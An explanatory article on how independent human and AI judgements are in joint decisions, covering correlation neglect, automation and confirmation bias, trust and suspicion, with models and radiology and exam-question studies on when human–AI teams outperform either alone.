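# Independence between people and AI programs in joint decisions, and its effects on confirmation bias, trust and suspicion

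## What does it mean for a person and a program to decide independently?

In many workplaces, people and computer programs now make decisions together. Doctors consult diagnostic software, pilots supervise automated flight decks, and intelligence analysts read AI-written summaries. The person usually makes the final decision, partly on the assumption that two judgements are safer than one. The added safety depends on how independent the two judgements are. If the person and the program make mistakes in the same cases, the second judgement adds little to the first, however often they agree.

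Three roles recur in these arrangements. The program is the AI or other automated system that supplies evidence, a score or a recommendation. The operator is the person who runs the program, feeds it data or reads its output. The decision-maker is the person with authority over the final choice, who may also be the operator.

For example, a man comes to a clinic with a fever and two weeks of coughing, and a radiographer (the technician who takes X-rays) takes an image of his chest. A program uses the image to calculate a score between 0 and 1 for the likelihood of pneumonia. A clinician looks at the same image and decides whether to start him on antibiotics. She is both operator and decision-maker if she runs the program herself, but if the radiographer runs it and gives her the score, the radiographer is the operator.

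### Where a program can take part

A program can enter this decision early or late. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the functions that automation can perform into four classes, which follow the order in which people handle information:

- **Gathering information.** The program retrieves the patient's earlier X-rays from the archive, or moves the new one to the top of the clinician's list.
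- **Analysing it.** The program calculates the pneumonia score, or outlines a pale patch in the lower left lung.
- **Choosing.** The program turns the analysis into a recommendation, such as antibiotics today.
- **Acting.** The program sends the prescription to the pharmacy.

Each class can be automated to any degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, and the level can differ between classes within one system. A clinic might fully automate retrieving old images but still have a human sign every prescription. In the common advisory arrangement, the program makes a recommendation and a person then accepts or rejects it.

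Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens built the model to help designers decide what to automate and how far. They judge a given type and level of automation mainly by how it affects human performance, and secondarily by how reliable the system is and how harmful a bad outcome would be. Human performance comes first because automation changes the work that remains, and can give the operator new work in coordinating with the machine.

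The stage matters for independence because it determines when the program begins to shape the clinician's thinking. A clinician who is free to choose any treatment, but has seen only the two earlier X-rays that the program retrieved, is less independent than she feels, because the program has already chosen what she compares the new image with. The program's influence is more visible at later stages. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 conclusion that people over-follow automated aids more when the aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports the analysis. This suggests that "start antibiotics" is a riskier output than an outlined patch, even when both come from the same calculation.

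### Four questions inside one word

To call the clinician and the program "independent" may answer any of four questions.

Independence depends partly on where the person and the program get their evidence. If a clinician and a program both work from a single image, a fault in the image affects both. If the clinician has not opened the image and relies instead on the sound of the patient's chest and his account of the illness, while the program has only the image, their evidence comes from separate sources. Many cases lie between these two, and the useful measure is overlap, the share of the program's evidence that the person already has. Overlap is complete if the clinician has seen the image and the program has nothing else, even if she knows more about the patient. If the program also uses a blood test that she has not seen, overlap is partial.

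Another is whether each side formed its opinion before learning the other's. This is independence of judgement. The clinician's judgement is independent if she writes down her reading before she opens the program's output, but not if the program's score is already on the screen when she first looks at the image. She can also influence the program. If she types "probable pneumonia" on the request form, and the program takes the form as input along with the image, then a score that appears to confirm her opinion is partly based on it.

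Independence also depends on whether the clinician and the program weigh the same factors. The program might base its score on the shape and brightness of the patch, while the clinician puts most weight on the fever and on how quickly the man fell ill. But if the developer trained the program on old reports from the clinician's own department, the program would tend to reproduce the department's habits, including mistaking old scars for fresh infection. Both could then mistake the scar for pneumonia because they weigh evidence in the same way, even if they read different images taken a week apart.

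The last question is whether the person who runs the program also makes the decision. A clinician who runs the program herself can crop the image differently and try again until she gets a score she likes. She cannot do this if a radiographer runs it and gives her only the result, but she then depends on the radiographer to choose what goes into the program and which results to pass on.

These four questions would allow sixteen arrangements even if each had a yes-or-no answer, and overlap and weighting are matters of degree. An arrangement can be independent in one respect and dependent in another. Suppose the patient coughed during the exposure, blurring the image at the base of the left lung. The clinician and the program read it without access to each other's results, so their judgements are fully independent. But they share the same image, and both report a shadow because the blur looks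 like one. The reverse happens when they have separate images from separate days, but the clinician sees the program's score before she looks at hers. Her judgement is then influenced by the program's even though their evidence is independent.

Statisticians have an exact version of the idea. Let T be the true state of the lung, and let A and B be the two readings. The readings are conditionally independent if

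P(A and B | T) = P(A | T) × P(B | T),

which means that, for someone who already knew the truth about the lung, learning one reading would give no help in predicting the other. Frequent agreement does not break this condition, since two good readers will often agree simply because both are right. What breaks it is a tendency for their errors to coincide. Suppose the clinician and the program each miss one pneumonia in ten. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same case about once in a hundred. If blurred images cause every miss on both sides, both miss one in ten, and the second reader has caught nothing. A person who still counts the two readings as separate evidence commits what researchers call correlation neglect.

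### Confirmation bias and automation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice or credit evidence more readily when it fits what one already believes. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, applies the term to both the search for evidence and its interpretation. A clinician who is sure of pneumonia after listening to a patient's chest may look longest at the part of the image where she expects to find it. She may then accept a high score from the program but blame a low one on the quality of the image. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describe the same pattern among users of AI systems, who may rely too much on a model that reinforces their views and too little on one that could correct them. They expect it most in people who are confident in their own judgement and know little about how the system works.

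Automation bias means following a program's output, or its lack of output, despite available evidence that the program is wrong. It leads to two kinds of error. The clinician makes an error of commission if she prescribes antibiotics because of a high score, although last year's X-ray, one click away, shows the same patch unchanged. She makes an error of omission if she sends the man home because the program raised no alert, although his fever and the sound of his chest were both reasons to examine him further.

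A 1992 aviation experiment, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, suggests how large the effect can be. Mosier and co-workers put pilots through a simulated engine fire in which an automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the healthy engine. The cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, but 75% of the pilots followed it. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error, so a fair number of pilots would have shut down the wrong engine even without automated advice.

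A clinician who follows a wrong score shows automation bias only if evidence against the score was within her reach. Otherwise she has made a mistake of another kind. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of the bias by what she did with that evidence. In the weak form, which they treat as close to negligence, she never opens last year's X-ray. In the strong form, which they treat as deference to the machine, she opens it, sees the unchanged patch, and follows the score anyway. They also suggest that errors made under an unreasonable workload can fall outside the concept. This seems right, and it means that if a hospital gives its clinicians ten seconds per image, whoever set that pace is largely at fault.

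Confirmation bias and automation bias can be hard for an observer to tell apart. For example, a clinician might see a high score from the program and diagnose pneumonia without reading an old X-ray that should have stopped her. Confirmation bias is the more likely explanation if she already believed the patient had pneumonia before she saw the score, and automation bias if she had thought the lungs were clear. Only a record of her opinion from before she saw the score can show which was the case, which is one practical reason to keep her judgement independent of the program's. The biases can also push in opposite directions, as when a clinician who is convinced that the lungs are clear sees a score of 0.9.

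### Trust and reliance

Trust is the willingness to depend on the program under uncertainty. The clinician trusts it if she would be willing to send the man home on a low score without reading the image herself, knowing that the score could be wrong. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, instead define trust as an attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They report that the most widely used definition is from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, who define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Lee and See object that a willingness is an intention to act, and that people's intentions also depend on their workload and self-confidence.

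Reliance is the observable use of the program's output in a decision. The clinician relies on the score if she changes her diagnosis from "clear" to "pneumonia" after seeing it, whatever she feels about the program. On either definition of trust, trust and reliance can occur separately. A clinician may trust the program but have no time to start it. She may also distrust it but use it because the clinic's rules require her to, a possibility that Raees and Papangelis (2026) raise in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Automation bias can also occur without much trust. In 2000, Skitka and co-workers found only a weak relationship between believing that computers make better decisions and making errors of commission. They attributed the errors more to people's reluctance to make the effort to check.

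Agreement is a poor measure of reliance. If the clinician would have diagnosed pneumonia anyway, her agreement with a high score doesn't show whether she used it, so an experimenter needs her opinion before and after she sees the program's output. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis selected for their review, 20 split the decision into sequential steps and only four had a concurrent design (some counted as both).

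People can rely on a program too much or too little. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

### Suspicion

Suspicion is an active state that combines uncertainty, thought and suspected ill intent. Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield, in *The construct of suspicion*, require all three at once, which separates suspicion from low trust. A clinician who ignores the program because she has concluded that it is inaccurate has low trust, but she is no longer uncertain or looking for an explanation. She would be suspicious if she noticed that all the scores had risen since the last software update, did not know why, and kept thinking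 about possible explanations, including that the vendor wants to sell more follow-up scans.

The program in this example does not need to have its own intentions. *Suspicion, Trust, and Automation* (Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues, 2017) attributes the suspected ill intent to someone behind the technology, such as its developer, the organisation that uses it, or a hacker.

The clinician can also become suspicious of the patient. Suppose the man with the cough needs a clear chest X-ray to start a new job, and he has brought an image from another clinic. The program gives it a score of 0.05, but the clinician can hear that something is wrong in his chest, and she begins to wonder whether the image is his. She may doubt the patient and the origin of the image while trusting the program completely.

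## How much does agreement prove when both rely on the same evidence?

Suppose the clinician puts the chance of pneumonia at 82%, and the program's score is also 0.82. If the program's evidence is entirely separate from hers, and about half of such patients have pneumonia, the agreement should raise her estimate to about 95%. If the program has only evidence she has already seen, she should stay at 82%. A clinician who goes to 95% in both cases is showing correlation neglect. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the cases in between, and works out when a person does better without the program and when the program does better without the person.

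### Evidence as a pool of cues

Kong and colleagues divide evidence into cues, each pointing towards one of two answers. The clinician's cues might include the pale patch on the image, the fever and a crackle in the chest. The program has its own cues, some of which the clinician may also have. The researchers assume that the cues are conditionally independent, so the two judgements depend on each other only through shared cues.

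The weight of a cue is its log-likelihood ratio, the natural logarithm of how many times as likely the cue is with pneumonia as without it. If a crackle is three times as common with pneumonia, its weight is log 3, or about 1.1. Cues that are more common without pneumonia have negative weights. The weights of independent cues add up. If both answers are equally likely at the outset, the total is the log-odds of pneumonia. Log-odds of x correspond to a probability of eˣ / (1 + eˣ), so 0 means 50%, 1.5 means 82% and 3 means 95%.

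The model needs only a few symbols (h stands for human and a for AI):

- **ℓₕ and ℓₐ** are the total log-likelihood ratios of the person's cues and the program's cues.
- **τₕ and τₐ** are their capabilities. Capability is the number of cues a source has, multiplied by how informative one cue is. It is also the average log-odds that the source gives in favour of the truth.
- **λ** is the overlap coefficient, the number of shared cues divided by the number of cues the program has.
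- **α** is the person's awareness of overlap, from 0 to 1. She behaves as if the overlap were α × λ, so 0 is complete correlation neglect and 1 is full awareness.
- **β** is her trust weight. At 1 she counts the program's evidence in full, below 1 she discounts it, and above 1 she inflates it.

Kong and colleagues also assume that each cue's value follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), centred at one value for patients with pneumonia and another for patients without. A source working alone is then right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. This is 69% for a capability τ of 0.5, 76% for 1 and 84% for 2.

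The overlap coefficient, λ, is not symmetrical. If the clinician has ten cues, the program has four, and they share two, λ is 0.5 because she has half of the program's cues, even though the program has only a fifth of hers. Measuring overlap as a share of the program's cues suits her purposes, because she needs to know how much of the program's output is new to her.

### What two equal readings are worth

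When the person and the program are equally capable, the correct way to combine their log-odds is to multiply each by 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the overlap, and add the results. If both report log-odds of 1.5 and the overlap is 0.5, the multiplier is two-thirds and the combined log-odds are two-thirds of 3, or 2, which is a probability of 88%. The last column below gives the equivalent number of fully separate sources, 2/(1 + λ).

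| Overlap (λ) | Correct log-odds | Correct probability | Equivalent separate sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 95% | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2.4 | 92% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 88% | 1.33 |
| 0.75 | 1.7 | 85% | 1.14 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 82% | 1 |

A clinician who ignores the overlap estimates a 95% probability of pneumonia in every row. At full overlap, she expects to be wrong in about 5% of such cases but is wrong in 18%. Pneumonia is the more likely diagnosis at either probability, but the error may change what she does next. If the clinic starts treatment without further tests when the probability is above 90%, she wrongly skips the tests in the last three rows.

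### Do people count shared evidence twice?

Many people count shared evidence more than once, though it depends on how complicated the situation is. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked people to estimate how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers each produced an independent estimate. One group saw all four. The other saw computer A's estimate and three messages, each giving the average of A's estimate and a different computer's. Both groups had the same information, because the second group could recover the original estimates by undoing the averages.

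In one round the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Anyone who averaged those got a higher figure, 9.88, because computer A's estimate of 12 was part of every message. The true number was 10, so 9.88 was closer than 7.75 in that round. Correlation neglect makes people too sensitive to whatever source is repeated, but it doesn't consistently push them in one direction.

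Enke and Zimmermann measured how much people neglect the overlap between messages, on a scale from 0 (the correct calculation) to 1 (complete neglect). The median was 0.68 for people who received overlapping messages and 0.05 for the others. Higher pay barely changed the median for the overlapping messages, which was 0.65. Most people corrected for the overlap either fully or barely at all, so the median does not describe a typical person. When the experimenters cut the task down to two messages, the median for the overlapping messages fell to 0.

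That last result may not apply to a clinician with one program, even though she also has only two opinions to combine. Enke and Zimmermann told their participants exactly how the messages were made, and let them start only after they had answered test questions about it. A clinician seldom knows which features of the image or the record produced the program's score, so even if she understands double-counting, she may not know whether the overlap is 0.2 or 0.9.

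### How overlap affects accuracy

In the model, a person adds ℓₕ and ℓₐ after multiplying them by two weights:

wₕ = (τₕ − αλτₐ) / (τₕ − α²λ²τₐ)

wₐ = β × τₕ(1 − αλ) / (τₕ − α²λ²τₐ)

She diagnoses pneumonia if the total is above zero. With α and β both at 1, these are the best possible weights. With α at 0, she gives her own evidence a weight of 1 and the program's a weight of β, however much the two overlap. Her accuracy is Φ(r), where

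r = (wₕτₕ + wₐτₐ) / √(2(wₕ²τₕ + wₐ²τₐ + 2wₕwₐλτₐ)).

The top line is how far the total leans towards the truth on average, and the bottom line is how much it varies from case to case. Overlap adds to that variation through the last term of the bottom line, because a shared cue that happens to be misleading misleads her twice.

Suppose the clinician has two equally informative cues, the patch on the image and the sounds in the chest, and a capability of 1. The program has only the patch, so its capability is 0.5, the overlap is 1, and the correct weight for the program is zero. Working alone, she is right with probability Φ(√0.5), or about 76%. If she adds the program's log-odds to hers, the numerator is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and the denominator is √(2 × (1 + 0.5 + 1)) = √5, or 2.24. The ratio is 0.67, which lowers her accuracy to about 75%.

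The lost point comes from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose that for one patient, the patch has a log-likelihood ratio of +0.8 and the chest sounds have −1.2. Together they make −0.4, a 40% chance of pneumonia. The program looks at the same patch and also reports +0.8. If the doctor adds this to her total, she gets +0.4, a 60% chance, and changes her diagnosis although she has learned nothing new.

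Kong and colleagues treat the trust weight, β, as a habit of discounting the program's scores, not as a belief that the program is weak. They reason that if a weak program's scores are well calibrated, its weakness already shows in scores close to 50%. When such a program does give 0.9, the score deserves as much weight as a 0.9 from a strong program. Because researchers estimate β from people's decisions, it measures reliance more directly than trust.

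The model also assumes that the person knows how capable both sides are. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) drops this assumption and finds that a decision-maker who is unsure how good the program's predictions are may gain nothing from them, even if she reasons perfectly. So few real clinicians could reach the best weights above, however skilled they are with probabilities.

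### When the team, the person or the program does best

With the best weights, a person who uses a program is always at least as accurate as either of them alone. Correlation neglect breaks this guarantee. For a person who ignores overlap completely, Kong and colleagues find three regions, depending on the program's capability and the overlap:

- **Complementarity:** the person with the program is the most accurate.
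- **Impairment:** the person alone is the most accurate.
- **Automation:** the program alone is the most accurate.

The program helps the person only if its capability exceeds τₕ(β + 2λ − 2)/β, or τₕ(2λ − 1) when the trust weight β is 1. In that case, if she already has less than half of the program's evidence (λ < 1/2), the threshold is negative and even a very weak program helps, but if she has more than half, a program below the threshold makes her judgment worse. With the same trust weight, the program alone does better than the pair once its capability exceeds τₕ(1 + √(1 + 8λ))/(4λ).

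Improving a weak program can make its user less accurate. A clinician with a capability of 1 scores 76.0% alone. With an overlap of 0.9 and a trust weight of 1, her accuracy with the program falls to a low of 75.1% as the program's capability rises from zero to about 0.29. Her accuracy returns to 76.0% when the program's capability is 0.8 and reaches 76.8% at 1.07, where the program alone is as accurate as the pair. Above 1.07, the program alone is more accurate.

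This happens because her cues are weighted unevenly. At this overlap, nine of every ten cues the program gains are ones she already has. When it holds only a few of her cues, those count double and the rest count once, which distorts her judgement. Once it holds nearly all of them, nearly all count double, so the weights are nearly even again. At an overlap of 1 and equal capability, every cue counts exactly twice, and she makes the same decisions as she would alone.

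By the formula, when both answers are equally likely beforehand, double-counting lowers the accuracy of a person with a trust weight of 1 by at most about 1.4 percentage points. It distorts her confidence much more, as the earlier jump from 82% to 95% shows, but counting right and wrong answers doesn't measure this. Kong and colleagues also analyse log loss, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily than hesitant ones. Log loss is the better measure whenever someone else will act on the clinician's stated probability.

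Trust moves both boundaries of the middle region. The table gives Kong and colleagues' thresholds for a person with a capability of 1 who neglects overlap.

| Trust weight (β) | Overlap above which a weak program does harm | Capability the program needs to help, at overlap 0.9 | Capability at which the program does better alone, at overlap 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
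| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 1.72 |

Trusting the program somewhat too little partly offsets the mistake of neglecting overlap, because it reduces the weight of the evidence that a person counts twice. In the example of the patch and the chest sounds, halving the trust weight raises her accuracy from 74.9% to 75.6%, most of the way to the 76.0% she would reach alone. If a hospital taught its staff to trust the program fully without also teaching them about overlap, it could make them slightly less accurate.

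The same discount hurts the clinician's results when the program is strong and brings new evidence. With a program capability of 1.5 and an overlap of 0.5, the program alone reaches 80.7%. The clinician reaches 81.2% at a trust weight of 1, but only 80.2% at a trust weight of 0.5, which is worse than the program alone. No single level of trust is correct for people who neglect overlap, and anyone who wants to adjust it first has to know how much the program's evidence repeats theirs.

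Based on this, Kong and colleagues suggest withholding the program's output while the program is too weak to help, showing it in the middle range of capability, and letting the program decide alone beyond that. They offer this rule only as a starting point for testing in each field. Their suggestion that developers train programs to predict what people miss is safer, because at a fixed capability, less overlap always makes a neglectful user more accurate.

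### The February 2026 framework

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) is an earlier version of the theory by the same six researchers. In it, the person estimates a quantity, such as a dose or a price, and her loss is the square of her error. She starts with some prior knowledge, whose precision is τ₀. The framework has no trust weight. The person either combines the evidence perfectly or neglects overlap completely. Amin and colleagues cite several experiments, including one with radiologists, as evidence that people neglect overlap.

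Its most general result is that a program's benefit equals the value its new information would have if the person used it perfectly, minus a penalty for how far their actual use falls short. The program does harm exactly when the penalty is larger than that value. This result holds for any kind of misuse and for several measures of error, including squared error and log loss.

Both versions have an overlap cutoff of one half, but they differ at high overlap. Amin and colleagues find that above an overlap of 1/2 + τₕ/(2(τ₀ + τₕ)), the pair is never the best option, however capable the program is. If the person's evidence and her prior knowledge are equally precise, this second cutoff is 0.75. If both precisions are 1 and the overlap is 0.85, her average squared error is 0.50 alone and 0.54 with a program half as precise as she is. With a program exactly as precise as she is, it is 0.52, while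 either of them alone would have an error of 0.50.

The difference arises because she counts some evidence twice but her prior knowledge only once, so that evidence gets too much weight relative to what she already knew. If τ₀ is zero, the cutoff rises to 1, and all the thresholds match those of Kong and colleagues at a trust weight of 1. Kong and colleagues find the same effect in yes-or-no decisions when one answer is more likely at the outset. The region where the pair does best then disappears before overlap reaches 1. In most medical screening, most of the people screened are healthy, so the even-odds results probably understate the harm there.

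Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that 0.1% of patients have. The doctor and the program each detect 70% of true cases and each wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. A flag from one of them means only a 6.5% chance of disease. If their errors are independent, a flag from both means an 83.1% chance. The chance rises so much because both would wrongly flag only one in ten thousand healthy patients. But if the program's flag merely repeats the doctor's reading of the same image, the chance stays at 6.5%. A doctor who misses this overlap would treat patients with 83% confidence that they are ill, when more than nine in ten are healthy.

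Amin and colleagues also argue that overlap depends mainly on the field of work and stays roughly stable as programs improve. If a better program draws more cues at random from the same accessible pool, the ratio of familiar to unfamiliar cues stays constant. The overlap would change if the pool changed, for example because the program gained access to a new kind of sensor, or if people began to attend to different cues.

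### A test on exam questions

Kong and colleagues fitted their model to data from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), a study in which participants recruited online answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each participant was randomly assigned help from one of two 2024 language models, GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. In the part of the study that Kong and colleagues used, participants first answered alone and stated their confidence, then chatted freely with the language model and answered again. Chang and colleagues found that participants corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

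The full study had 643 workers. Kong and colleagues kept only cases where a worker answered the same question before and after the chat and the program committed to a definite option. This left 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers, whose accuracy rose from 61% to 82%, a gain of 21 points. The selection probably makes the programs look more helpful than they were. If 60% of answers were right at the start, the rates at which Chang and colleagues found wrong answers becoming right and right answers becoming wrong would give a gain of only about 15 points.

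Workers with GPT-4o reached 85.1% accuracy, but GPT-4o alone reached 88.4%, which puts that pairing in the automation region of the map. Workers with Llama reached 79.5% and Llama alone 78.7%, a difference too small to show which did better. People seem to have treated the two programs alike, and Kong and colleagues attribute about 93% of the difference in gain between the programs to how often each was right.

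Kong and colleagues estimate the trust weight at 0.285, or 0.254 by a second method, so workers gave the program little more than a quarter of the weight it deserved. To test whether more trust would have helped, they simulated a rule that picks the answer more likely to be correct, given the worker's confidence and the program's record on the question. Where worker and program disagreed, the rule followed GPT-4o 92% of the time, compared with 70% for the real workers, and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers, who could read the program's reasoning and sometimes see that it was wrong.

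The figure of 0.285 reflects workers' limited information as well as any distrust. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the program's evidence by running each question up to 50 times and counting how often the program was right. For about 62% of the answer pairs, it was right every time or wrong every time, and they set its log-odds near +5.3 or −5.3, equivalent to 99.5% certainty. No worker saw those repeated runs. Someone who reads a single answer in a chat cannot tell a question that the program always gets right from one that it gets right half the time, so she will seem to discount the program even if she trusts it as far as her information allows.

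The data reveal much less about correlation neglect. Kong and colleagues estimated overlap and awareness in two ways, and the results conflict:

| Method | Overlap, GPT-4o | Overlap, Llama | Awareness (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred from workers' final answers | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.315 |
| Measured from which questions each side finds hard | 0.07 | 0.13 | 1 |

The methods give different results even for which program overlaps more with people. Kong and colleagues prefer the direct measurement, which also gives an overlap of about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and none in moral reasoning. If those figures are right, workers had little shared evidence to count twice, and the study had little chance of detecting any harm from double counting. Kong and colleagues reject complete neglect, but one of their tests barely reaches significance (p = 0.048), and another shows only that some overlap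 exists.

The model also fits the experiment imperfectly in other ways. The questions had four options, but the model has only two. The formula gives GPT-4o an accuracy of 84%, below its actual 88.4%. Each worker used only one program, so differences between the programs' results may partly reflect differences between the workers. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that language models do not literally draw cues from a pool, and they warn that estimates from online workers may not apply to medicine or hiring.

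To make its own estimates, a hospital would need the following data for each patient: the program's score, the clinician's readings before and after seeing that score, and the correct diagnosis.

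## Should the person and the program weigh the same factors or divide them?

A clinic could have the clinician and its pneumonia program both assess all the evidence (the image, the fever, the chest sounds and the blood test), so that each can catch the other's mistakes. Or it could have the program read the image and the clinician examine the patient without seeing the image, then have someone combine the two results. Dividing the evidence this way reduces overlap, so each result adds more to the other, but nobody takes a second look at either part. The clinic could also divide the patients, letting the program decide the clear cases alone and sending the rest to the clinician.

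*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with a program did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. They tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the program, and worse than the program alone when the program was better. An average over so many tasks could not show which mistakes caused the losses, or whether dividing the work would avoid them. Later studies, mostly in radiology, have examined both questions.

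### An experiment with 227 radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's health system. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the program's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The program was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image, so the radiologist alone could take the history into account.

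Most of these chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The program scored 0.85 on a standard scale for telling ill patients from healthy ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That was better than 78% of the participants. An ideal combination of the program's prediction and the radiologist's reading would have scored 0.88.

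The clinical history reduced the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the panel's diagnosis by 4%. The program's predictions brought the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the program's, but on average no closer to the panel's diagnosis. The predictions also slowed the radiologists by about 4%. The comparison with the panel may slightly overstate the benefit of the history, because the panel had read it too, and a misleading note could have swayed both the panel and the radiologists in the same direction.

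The predictions made no difference on average because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better with a prediction when the program gave a condition a very low probability, and worse when the prediction fell in the middle of the range. They also did better when they had been unsure beforehand, and worse when they had already been confident that the patient was clear. More evidence would not make radiologists systematically worse off if they combined it correctly, so they must have made mistakes in combining it.

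### Two mistakes in combining the evidence

To identify the mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this equation to the radiologists' estimates:

log-odds after seeing the prediction = b × (weight of the prediction) + d × (radiologist's own log-odds)

For a perfect reasoner, b and d are both 1, and the prediction is weighted only for what it adds to her own reading. The radiologists gave the program far less weight than their own reading (the estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d), a mistake the researchers call automation neglect. Simple distrust is an unlikely explanation, since only 16% of participants thought the program was inaccurate. The estimate of 0.26 is close to the trust weight of 0.285 that Kong and colleagues estimated for online workers, although the two studies measure the program's evidence differently.

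The other mistake was to treat the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. This is a broader form of correlation neglect, and it can move a person's estimate too far in the right direction or move it in the wrong direction.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain condition and the program gives one patient a 30% chance of having it. Taken alone, that prediction is evidence for the condition, because it is well above 10%. But the radiologist has already seen a shadow on the image and put the chance at 60%. If the program usually gives 60% or more for shadows like this one, its prediction is lower than she should have expected, and she should become less sure. If she instead treats the prediction as evidence independent of the shadow, she becomes more sure, going from 60% to about 67% with the estimated values of b and d. Radiologists in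 the experiment made the same mistake. When the program's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, though a correct calculation would have lowered them.

Automation neglect cannot explain this harm, because a person who adjusts an estimate too little, but in the right direction, still ends up closer to the right answer. To test the second explanation, Agarwal and colleagues sorted the cases by what ignoring the shared image would do to a radiologist's estimate, then measured how her error actually changed when she saw the prediction. Errors are on a scale from 0 to 1.

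| Effect of ignoring the shared image | Share of cases | Measured change in error |
|---|---|---|
| Moves her the right way, but no further than it should | 25% | −0.095 |
| Moves her the right way, but too far | 52% | +0.032 |
| Moves her the wrong way | 23% | +0.042 |

The gains and losses nearly cancel when weighted by how often they occur, which fits the lack of change on average. However, 48% of the radiologists improved with the predictions. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference.

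### Who should decide which cases?

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out the best rule for assigning each X-ray, based on the program's prediction, to the program alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. They set the cost of a radiologist's reading at $10 and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis. For airspace opacity (a pale area in the lungs, as in pneumonia), the program should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should take up to 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the prediction.

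Showing the radiologist the program's prediction was rarely the best option. When the program was confident that the patient was clear, it did better alone than a radiologist who saw its prediction, and when it was uncertain, the radiologist did better without it. If radiologists combined evidence correctly, the rule would give them the prediction far more often. The researchers conclude that, unless someone can correct radiologists' mistakes in combining evidence, either the radiologist or the program should decide most cases alone.

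The study calculated this result from past readings, one condition at a time, and no hospital has yet used its rule. The rule could also change how radiologists read X-rays, because they would know that any X-ray they received was difficult for the program. The program was an image classifier published in 2019, and the researchers leave open whether the result would hold for generative AI.

### When extra information helps

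Agarwal and colleagues give an example of a fact that an image cannot show. A pale area on a chest X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is the likely cause if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if he has no cough. A program that receives only the image has to give both patients the same score.

A fact like this helps if, among patients with the same image score, it is more common in those with the disease than in those without, or less common:

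P(fact | disease, score) / P(fact | no disease, score) ≠ 1

If the ratio is 1, the fact adds nothing, however medically relevant it sounds. The blood test might predict pneumonia well in general but add nothing once the image score is known, in which case any weight the clinician gives it only adds noise to the decision.

In Kong and colleagues' model, a program with a capability of 2 is right 84% of the time when both answers are equally likely. Suppose a clinician adjusts the program's log-odds using something else she knows, and her adjustments have a standard deviation of 2 among patients with the same diagnosis. Accuracy rises to 92% if the adjustments reflect independent evidence with a capability of 2 and falls to 76% if they are unrelated to the disease, though she could feel equally well informed in both cases.

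Even a real clue can lower accuracy if she gives it too much weight. In the same model, adding a clue with capability c to a stronger program with capability τ lowers accuracy once the clue's weight exceeds 2τ/(τ − c) times the correct weight. For a very weak clue, that is about twice the correct weight. People can easily overweight a vivid detail by that much, such as a patient's resemblance to a case the clinician once missed.

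The history, which the program lacked, improved the radiologists' estimates. But when the program's prediction was below 0.2, the program alone was closer to the panel than the radiologists who saw the prediction. On average, their changes made these confident predictions less accurate.

### The case for separate roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind this experiment, and the physician Eric Topol drew a general proposal from such findings in a 2025 editorial, *Beyond Assistance*. According to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, they argue that radiologists do not know when to trust the program and when to trust themselves. If both carry out the same reading, radiologists sometimes follow bad suggestions and sometimes dismiss good ones. Rajpurkar and Topol would give each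 side its own part of the work, in one of three workflows:

- **AI first.** The program prepares the case, for example by gathering the clinical background from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the image.
- **Doctor first.** The radiologist starts the diagnosis, and the program does complementary work such as writing the report and recommending follow-up.
- **Case allocation.** The department sorts cases by how complex and how clear they are. The program handles some alone, a radiologist handles others alone, and both work on the rest.

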